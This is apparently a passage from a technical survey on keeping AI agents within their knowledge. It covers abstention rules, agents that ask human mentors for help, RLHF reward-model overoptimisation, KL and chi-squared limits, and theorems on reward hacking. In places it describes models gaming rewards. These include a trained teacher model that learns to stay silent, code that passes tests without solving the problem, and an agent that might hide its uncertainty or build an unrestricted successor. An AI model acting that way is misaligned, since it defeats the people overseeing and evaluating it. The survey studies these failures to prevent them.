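A filter has to work out a replacement action for every situation, whereas an agent that abstains leaves the decision to a default or a person.

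Tanwisuth and Leja want an agent to abstain when its decision margin is small, meaning that the best action is only slightly better than the next best. They propose building this rule into how the agent represents its situation. Engineers often simplify a problem by grouping states in which the same action is best, which preserves the best policy but discards the margin.

A small margin can mean that the agent knows too little to choose. It can also mean that two actions are equally good, in which case abstaining achieves nothing. What matters is how much the agent should expect to lose by picking the option with the higher estimate when the other may be better. If the margin is m and its error is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the expected loss is

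s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−m/s) is the chance that the other option is really the better one. The table applies this to three choices the packing arm might face, taking each estimate to be right on average given the data.

| Choice | Option A | Option B | Margin | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two well-tested grips | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0 | 0.006 |
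| Two barely tested motions | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Usual route or untested shortcut | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 2.00 ± 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

The grips and the barely tested motions have the same margin, but the expected loss is 40 times larger for the motions. The shortcut has by far the largest margin, so a rule based on margins would let the arm take it despite knowing very little about it. If the estimate of 2.00 came from an optimiser that had searched many shortcuts, the true loss would be larger still. A margin is therefore a poor measure of ignorance on its own, but it becomes useful when the agent also knows the margin's error and abstains only if the expected loss is greater than the loss from abstaining.

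Comparing actions only with each other also misses cases where they are all bad. If passing the packer on the left carries a 10% chance of a collision and passing on the right carries 20%, the left is better by a clear margin, but the arm should still take neither route. The comparison has to include waiting.

Tanwisuth and Leja name three obstacles to their proposal. The computational obstacle is finding margins when there are very many actions. Continuous actions add another difficulty because the runner-up is always almost identical to the best action. Moving at 1.01 m/s is worth nearly the same as moving at 1.00 m/s, so every margin is close to zero unless engineers first decide which actions count as different. The statistical obstacle is learning how large a margin each state needs without access to the true rewards or to how much is lost by deferring. The third obstacle, which they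 call epistemic, is setting the threshold when people are unsure or disagree about how much is lost through errors and deferrals.

#### Abstaining where good policies disagree

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, avoid estimating margins. Their setting is a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give a patient a treatment, and they learn from past records in four steps:

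1. Split the records in half, and use one half to find the policy with the best estimated results.
2. Collect all the policies whose estimated results are nearly as good.
3. Change each of these so that it abstains on any patient for whom it disagrees with the best one.
4. Use the other half of the records to choose among the changed policies.

When a policy abstains, it receives the average of the two possible outcomes plus a small bonus p. Suppose a patient would score 0.62 with treatment and 0.58 without, and p is 0.05. Abstaining scores 0.65, which is higher than either choice. Abstaining stops being worthwhile once the treatment changes the outcome by more than 0.10.

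The bonus makes learning much faster. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on regret is proportional to 1/(p × n × κ²), where n is the number of patients and κ is the smallest chance that any patient had of receiving either option. With a hundred times as many patients, the bound falls to about a hundredth of its previous value, compared with about a tenth without the bonus.

This method doesn't distinguish ignorance from a tie either. If a treatment makes no difference to some group of patients, policies that treat them and policies that don't will be equally good, so more data won't resolve the disagreement between them. Abstaining on those patients makes sense only if whoever takes over does better than a coin toss by p.

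Sawarni and colleagues also require κ to be above zero, so every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each option. Reducing κ from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by 100. Their method therefore handles weak evidence well but does not cover a motion the arm has never made.

#### Telling a language model that it may quit

Abstention can be very easy to add. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools. One version of the instructions required the model to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With this requirement, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the model only that it could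 quit raised safety by 0.17.

These results are encouraging for a change of a few sentences. Plaut points out that the experiment had no version that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the reminder to be careful may explain part of the gain.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent that abstains whenever it is unsure may learn nothing from abstaining. If it asks a person, called a mentor in this research, it can see what the mentor does and may need less help next time.

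#### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that can ask a mentor to act in its place. The agent considers a huge range of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. To decide whether to ask, it randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities. The mentor acts if the value it would achieve under those models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

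Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the chance of asking falls towards zero. They also prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause something.

For any event that has never happened, the proof constructs a copy of the true world model in which all reward stops forever once the event occurs. The two models have made identical predictions so far, so the data cannot rule out the copy. If β is high enough to include the copy, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, and the agent either does something else or asks for help.

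In principle this deals with the cardboard tube, because the agent's collection of models includes one in which swinging a box past a person with a tube is a disaster. The designers don't have to think of tubes in advance, as long as the camera can see them. The method needs an enormous amount of computation, and Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models.

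The agent may also need to be extremely pessimistic. The chance that it breaks a given precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of the altered copy. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and doubts how useful a highly pessimistic agent would be.

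Precedent is also an imperfect guide to harm, because an agent may have taken a harmful action many times before, as with the arm that repeatedly parks pallets in front of its supervisor's camera.

#### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a similar result with a simpler agent. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it initially believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, it expects little gain from trying anything new and believes that doing so could bring a reward of −L. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's estimate of its average future reward, weighted towards the near future, falls to −1 or below.

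If the agent assigns probability q to a permanent reward of −L, its estimate is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. This bound falls to −1 when q is 2/(L + 1). With L at 999, the mentor takes over by the time the agent assigns a 0.2% probability to permanent disaster.

The capability guarantee is that the agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor at almost every step. It learns by occasionally handing control to a randomly chosen mentor, and the share of time that mentors are in control shrinks towards zero.

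The mentor's share of control shrinks very slowly. With the schedule in the proof and γ at 0.99, the mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, which is a little over a day of work at ten steps per second. After a billion steps, or about three years without a break, the share would be about 26%. Engineers could choose a different schedule, but they would then need a new proof.

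The safety guarantee is that the agent's own policy will not cause a given event until a mentor has caused it, provided that L is at least

2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and C is an unknown constant. L has to double for every extra bit. Even ignoring C, an event that takes 30 bits to describe needs an L of about a billion, and the mentor would then take over at a perceived risk of about two in a billion. Real accidents probably take far more than 30 bits to describe.

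Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty, so it can't reach a level of performance that would itself be a new kind of event. The mentors have to be safe even when they take over a situation that somebody else created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

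#### Learning when a situation is familiar

Plaut and colleagues give a more concrete rule. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. If the mentor has already shown that action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor for help and copies what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

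The rule depends on an assumption called local generalization, which limits how quickly the risk of following earlier advice grows as the situation changes. For example, suppose each centimetre of difference in a box's position adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of following the mentor's earlier advice. If the box is 3 cm from its position in the earlier case, the added risk is at most 0.3 points.

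This work builds on an earlier model from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), in which the agent maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Multiplying the chances penalises small risks much more than averaging them would. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. An agent that will run for longer therefore has to be stricter about what counts as similar.

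The newer paper proves that any agent which avoids catastrophe in this sense also gets nearly as much reward as its mentor. The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. The mentor's score is based on the states the mentor would have reached, so an agent in "Hell" counts as a failure. Both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help fall to zero over time.

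As with the Golden Handcuffs, the time needed can be impractically long. With the settings in the proof, the agent asks for help on at least a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of its steps, where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, this is at least 3% with one dimension and 42% with seven. Seven dimensions are enough to describe the joint angles of a typical robot arm and nothing else. Lowering the share to 1% with seven dimensions would take at least 10³² steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could improve the bounds a lot.

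The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, and in practice this may be the harder problem. Plaut describes a test by Czempin and colleagues (2026) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. But the agent had learned to go right, so when the experimenters moved the coin, it jumped past the coin and ran to the right-hand wall.

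An agent that noticed the change could have asked for help, and a mentor would have played the rest of the level. But asking when an ensemble signalled an unfamiliar situation worked no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Asking when the policy's most probable action had a low probability worked better. That signal is closely related to a decision margin, so the result is some evidence for Tanwisuth and Leja's idea, although Plaut says every method had moderate success at best. Giving the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step worked about as well as using the low-probability signal, because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin.

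Asking also uses up people's time. A robot arm that makes ten decisions per second and asks for help on 0.1% of them makes 36 requests an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, one person can handle at most three arms, which would take up 54 minutes of every hour. Each arm also needs something safe to do while it waits, so an agent that can ask for help still needs to be able to abstain.

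Plaut accepts that an agent with bad aims might hide its uncertainty to avoid asking for help, and intends the approach for training agents to be cooperative in the first place. A separate safety filter has an advantage here because it checks the proposed action whether or not the agent reports uncertainty.

### Where to set the threshold, and who decides

Sawarni and colleagues trace the basic rule for abstaining to a 1970 paper by Chow. An agent should abstain when the expected cost of an error is more than the cost of abstaining. If deferring costs 2 and an error costs 1,000, acting is worthwhile only when

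chance of error × 1,000 < 2

so the chance of error has to be below 0.2%. The Golden Handcuffs agent with L at 999 has the same threshold, because its estimate has to fall by 2 before a mentor takes over and a permanent disaster would lower it by 1,000.

The answer changes a great deal if people disagree about what an error costs.

| Cost of an error | Act only if the chance of error is below | Trials without an error needed to show this with 95% confidence |
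|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | about 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

Engineers can use data about the arm to find out how much the disagreement matters, though not to settle which row is right. Suppose that out of 10,000 deliveries, 9,000 have a chance of error below 0.02%, 100 have a chance above 2%, and 900 are in between. Everyone agrees that the arm should carry out the 9,000 and defer the 100. Deferring the other 900 would cost 1,800. If their average chance of error is 0.2%, carrying them out would cause about 1.8 errors, which would cost 180, 1,800 or 18,000, depending on whose figure for the cost of an error is right. More testing might also move many of the 900 into one of the undisputed groups.

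The company pays for delays and the packer suffers the injuries, so a company that sets both costs by itself has a reason to set the cost of an error too low. It would be fairer for engineers to estimate the probabilities and for the packers, or someone who represents them, to have a say in the costs. Whoever decides should work out how many errors the threshold would allow in a working day. An arm that makes 500 deliveries a day, each with a chance of error just under 0.2%, will make about one error a day. Hardly anyone would accept an injury a day, so if the errors are injuries, the figure of 1,000 was far too low.

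Oh and colleagues require the probability of catastrophe to be exactly zero, so they do not have to choose a penalty for it. This is attractive for injuries, but it amounts to giving an error an infinite penalty. An agent that is even slightly unsure could then never act, so the rule works only where engineers can be certain that an action is safe.

### When there is no safe fallback

The calculation so far assumes that deferring never causes an accident. If deferring causes one with probability q, the arm should act when its own chance of error is below q plus the 0.2%. With q at 0.1%, the threshold rises to 0.3%. If stopping would drop a heavy box on the packer's hand 5% of the time and carrying on would cause an injury 3% of the time, the arm should carry on. Both probabilities may be poor estimates, though, because we are assuming the arm is in an unfamiliar situation.

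A learned fallback is no more trustworthy in unfamiliar situations. In Seo and colleagues' system, the fallback policy learned from the same model as the filter, so it is least reliable once the robot is already in one. A mentor may not be able to help either if the box is already falling.

The best time to deal with this is before the arm reaches its boundary. The arm can reject any action that would leave it without a safe way out, like the filter that simulated the car coming to a stop. SOOPER's trusted policy takes over on the same principle. This works only if the arm has a safe way out to begin with. Plaut argues that developers should not deploy an agent in high-stakes work if nobody can supervise it even partially, but concedes that commercial pressure may lead them to do it anyway.

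Engineers can sometimes create a fallback by changing the task. If the packing arm never moves faster than 0.45 m/s near the bench, it can stop within about 2 cm. Stopping is then unlikely to hurt anyone, as long as the arm never carries a box above the packer's hands.

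## Language models trained against a learned reward

A language model's environment is much easier to predict than a packing bench. Each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is added to the end of the text, so nobody has to learn how the environment responds. Developers know far less about how good the finished answer is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the uncertainty in the reward, and the errors a language model can learn to exploit are those of the reward model.

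### How answers drift away from the comparisons

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a model that already writes passable answers. They sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model r so that

chance that people prefer answer a to answer b = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% of the time. The developers then treat the language model as a policy and each whole answer as one action. They sample answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

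The comparisons cover the kinds of answer the starting model tends to write. As training changes the model, the reward model must score answers unlike any that people compared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain that if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training will then lengthen answers well past the point where length helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

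### Best-of-N selection

Developers can also optimise against a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The optimiser's curse applies to every such choice.

Researchers usually measure how far selection moves the output by its KL divergence from the starting model, in nats. Rank all possible answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that the starting model's answers are spread evenly along it. The best of N answers then has density N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and the average of log u for the best answer is −1/N, so

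KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.4 nats for N = 10, about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model scores "yes" higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to repeat an answer in its N attempts, which is usually a safe assumption for an essay but not for a multiple-choice question.

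### Quality rises, then falls

Recent experiments still show that selecting from too many answers makes the chosen answers worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer school maths problems and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers per problem. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

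Gao and colleagues had measured this pattern in 2022. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

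- Best-of-N: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gains. Both depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-N reaches its highest gold score of 1 at a divergence of 4 nats, when N is about 150. The score is still 0.95 at N = 1,000, but falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its predictions at N = 60,000.

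Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers outside the reward model's training data. Normally distributed noise unrelated to quality would only have slowed the score's rise. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its optimisation exploited errors in the reward model about as much.

Later work found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

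The gold model is a weakness of the 2022 study, because two reward models may share blind spots that people don't have. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### Penalising unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block reduce the fall by subtracting a penalty from the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large error means the answer is probably unlike the typical ones, so they use the size of the error as the penalty. They train the network only on the school maths problems, but also test it on two other sets.

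| Accuracy at N = 512 | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better. So some of the benefit may come from preferring typical answers, and that preference would fail on questions where the typical answer is wrong. The penalty's weight also mattered a lot. In a separate sweep on school maths, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 72.5% with a fifth of the weight on the penalty to 81.0% with four fifths.

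*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. Its method uses conformal calibration to estimate the reward model's uncertainty and gives unreliable scores less influence on each update. The paper reports less exploitation of the reward model on three preference datasets. As with the packing arm, developers would need to repeat the calibration as training changes the language model's answers.

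### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, while all ten give an ordinary answer 1. The suspicious answer scores higher on average (1.2 against 1), but the ordinary answer scores higher if developers use the lowest score each answer receives (1 against −2).

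Hahami and colleagues show that these rules are two ends of one formula:

cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula gives the average score when β is very large and approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals another common rule, the average minus the variance divided by 2β. With β at 1, the suspicious answer gets −0.46 from the formula and −0.22 from the variance rule. With β at 0.25, it gets −1.6 from the formula and −4.5 from the variance rule, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.

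Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, so that developers have one fewer number to tune, but they acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and need not be equal. Their paper is purely theoretical. They calculate that with five reward models, the estimated variance would typically be off by about 71%, which would make the penalty very noisy.

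Shared errors are the more serious problem, as they were with the cardboard tube. If all ten reward models score longer answers higher, none of these rules will penalise a rambling answer. Hahami and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues, who found in experiments that cautious ensembles reduced exploitation of the reward model, and Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles helped but could share failures. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the lowest score can do worse than using the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

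### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers can also penalise KL divergence from the starting model, much as engineers can keep the packing arm close to the behaviour in its logs. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The model moved less far, but its gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

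KL divergence charges only for the logarithm of a change in probability. If the starting model gives some answer once in 22,000 attempts, a model that always gives it has a divergence of just 10 nats. The chi-squared divergence charges for the change itself. It equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the average of

new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer

over the new model's answers. This is an averaged version of the coverage ratio used for robots. For the model that always gives the rare answer, C is 22,000.

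Limiting C also limits how much the new model can gain from the reward model's errors. If the root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers is ε, the average error on the new model's answers is at most ε√C. With ε at 0.05, this limit is 0.1 when C is 4 and 0.5 when C is 100. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method using the same starting model and reward model can guarantee a loss below ε√C/4 on every problem, where C now describes the policy the method is compared with. Guaranteeing a smaller loss therefore requires better coverage or a better reward model.

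Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a small example to show how the two penalties differ. Suppose the starting model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1, once in 2,000 attempts, and a harmful one equally rarely. The harmful answer and all the others are worth 0. If people compare 1,000 pairs, there is about a 14% chance that they never see either rare answer, in which case the reward model may score the harmful answer 1 and the excellent one 0. The table shows the results of optimising against that reward model, with loss measured relative to always giving the decent answer.

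| Penalty weight β | Harmful answers with KL | Loss with KL | Harmful answers with chi-squared | Loss with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.9% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.001 |

With a weak KL penalty, the model comes to give mostly the harmful answer, while with a strong one it still gives many of its old worthless answers. The loss with KL stays at about 0.03 or higher whatever the penalty's weight.

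The practical advantage is less clear. Huang, Block and colleagues compared best-of-N, with N = 8,192, with a selection method based on chi-squared. These are the changes in accuracy on school maths, relative to single answers from a small model called Phi-3-Mini:

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
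| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The limit substantially improved results with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the better ones. Many of the differences across all the tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the limit, because its strength was tuned and N was not. A developer who can obtain a better reward model should probably do that before adding a limit.

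Yu, Wu and Block object that limits of this kind are too conservative, because they penalise every unusual answer equally, including good ones that the reward model scores correctly. Block co-wrote both papers. A penalty on uncertain answers lets the model move further if the uncertainty estimate is right, but a limit on movement still works when the estimate is wrong.

### When the reward model makes enormous errors

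A small KL divergence from the starting model does not guarantee that a policy gains little from errors in the learned reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the score has heavy tails, a policy can reach any average score while keeping the divergence as small as developers like.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t in the learned reward is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a billion. A policy that raises this to 1% of answers increases its average score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million in one answer in 100,000 gains the same 15 with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so their true quality has hardly changed. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats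 could raise the score by only about 0.02.

Kwa and colleagues give some reasons not to expect this in current systems. Their proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Developers can also cap the score, although in a job like trading shares this would teach the model to ignore very large gains and losses. The reward models they tested also seemed to have light tails. When they searched for text that one reward model scored very highly, the best they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they couldn't search every possible text.

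Even when a reward model's errors have light tails, training against it may not improve quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the errors have light tails and are unrelated to quality, but Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related in practice. In their example, the reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its errors on mediocre ones are twice as spread out as quality itself. The errors average zero and have light tails, yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers.

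A chi-squared limit handles the heavy-tailed case above, because the bound of ε√C holds whenever the average squared error is finite. Moving from errors above 1,000 to errors above a million reduces the KL divergence by a factor of about 500 but increases the chi-squared divergence by a factor of about 1,000.

### When the starting model is itself unsure

KL penalties are meant to keep a model close to behaviour that people trust, but they measure its divergence from a starting model that only imitates that behaviour and has to guess in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that optimisation can exploit those guesses. If the starting model gives a small probability to something a trusted person would never do, the trained model can do it while diverging only modestly from the starting model, even though its divergence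 from the person is infinite.

Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data, giving shorter ones more weight. The proof adapts the construction that made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent safe, but here it makes the imitator exploitable. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the imitator assigns it a probability of roughly one in 2³⁰, so a policy can make the switch with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats. That divergence does not grow with the length of the run, and more training data raises it only by making simple new events harder to find.

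Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and a second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

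The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the teacher could reliably get reward while both stayed silent. Most of the KL divergence from the original Mixtral came in the first few replies, because after several empty replies the original Mixtral also gave silence a high probability. Another language model rated the original teacher above the 10-nat teacher in about 85% of comparisons, and above the 20-nat teacher in about 89%.

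A limit of 10 nats over a whole conversation averages only 0.04 per token, but it allows any behaviour that the original model would show in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent throughout. When they made the conversations longer without raising the limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose. Developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation, since an average per token can hide a permanent change in behaviour.

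Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows that, even with a small KL budget, a trained model can switch to simple behaviour that people would be unlikely to show, though they accept that it does not confirm the whole theory. One objection is that the theorem describes an imitator no computer could run, and that the experiment used a crude reward few developers would choose. A chi-squared limit would make it much harder for a model to switch to behaviour that people rarely show, but it still relies on the imitator's probabilities, so it would not prevent behaviour to which the imitator wrongly assigns a high probability.

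Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it uses several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Wait | 10% | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| Send the customer's data | 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 80%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. One plausible model assigns zero probability to the person sending the data, so the imitator never sends it, and neither does any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator. If the true model of the person is among those considered, limiting divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the person.

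Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it. But where a failure could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to recommend an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a model surpasses people.

### Rewards that a computer can check

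For some tasks, developers can avoid the errors of a learned score by replacing the reward model with a check, such as running a program against a set of tests. In Yu, Wu and Block's results, accuracy fell because a reward model selected the answers. Selecting them with the answer key could not have lowered accuracy. A pass-or-fail score also has an upper limit, so no answer can earn an enormous score by mistake.

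But tests can miss faults that nobody wrote them to check for. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 10% of attempts and a faulty program that passes the tests in 1%. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, that program has a 91% chance of being correct, however many attempts it took. More attempts don't make the result less reliable, as they did with a learned reward, but they don't make it more reliable either.

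On a harder task, the model might write a correct program in only 0.1% of attempts, while 1% are still faulty programs that pass. Only about 9% of the passing programs are then correct. Training with an ideal KL penalty leaves this share unchanged, because both kinds of program earn the same reward and so become more likely by the same factor. In practice, training on one task also changes how the model behaves on others. If most rewarded programs on hard tasks are faulty, the model may learn what they have in common, such as returning the expected output for the tested inputs without solving the problem.

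Checkable rewards therefore still leave a problem wherever the tests miss something. Huang, Block and colleagues treat passing a set of tests or a proof checker as one possible definition of true quality, which is reasonable only if passing is all the user wants. They also note that a correct final answer can come with a faulty proof, and they expect their comparison of methods to give different results when graders check the proof too.

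Developers can measure part of the problem by keeping some tests out of training. If a model's programs pass 98% of the training tests but only 80% of the withheld ones, the model has probably learned to exploit gaps in the training tests. Different people should write the withheld tests, because the same author is likely to overlook the same things in both sets. If nobody thinks to test whether a program deletes the user's files, a program that does could still pass every test in both sets.

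## What a boundary can and cannot guarantee

Tests miss situations that nobody thought to include, and a learned model can be wrong about cases its training data did not cover. Researchers have proved several theorems about how much these gaps limit what engineers can guarantee. Some of the limits apply to every learner, while others disappear once the agent has better data, a safe fallback or someone to ask.

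### Imperfect models misrank some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of the same task as exploitable if some policy A earns more than some policy B in one model and less in the other. One of the models can be reality itself. The main theorem is that, when policies can vary continuously, two models are always exploitable unless they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies meets this continuity condition, and so does the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best.

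Suppose a policy sets the probability that the packing arm takes a faster route and, separately, the probability that it pauses before reaching over the bench. In reality, each extra percentage point of the faster route adds 1 to the return, and each extra point of pausing adds 2. In the learned model, a point of pausing adds only 1.9. If a new policy raises the probability of the faster route by 1.95 points and lowers the probability of pausing by 1 point, the model predicts a gain of 0.05, but the real return falls by 0.05.

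The proof generalises this example. A policy's return changes smoothly with its action probabilities, so each model has a direction of steepest improvement at every policy. If the two directions differ anywhere, some small change improves the return in one model and reduces it in the other. Otherwise, the directions match throughout some small region. The return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in any small region determines it everywhere, so the two models must then rank all policies the same way.

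An imperfect model therefore misranks some pairs of policies close to every policy, including the arm's logged routine. But the theorem does not show that an optimiser will find such a pair. In the example, an optimiser that follows the model's direction of steepest improvement raises the probability of pausing by 1.9 points for each point it adds to the probability of taking the faster route. The real return then rises by 4.8.

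The theorem does not show that the loss is large either. It does not involve data or epistemic uncertainty, so it is not evidence that optimisation drives agents into situations they do not understand. Misranked pairs exist in the middle of the logged data as well as beyond its edge, so an epistemic boundary cannot remove all of them. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, which a real arm does not have.

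### The same problem with rewards

The theorem extends an earlier one about reward functions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If one is the true reward and the other a proxy, an agent could improve its proxy score while doing a worse job. They prove that when policies can vary continuously, two non-trivial rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order.

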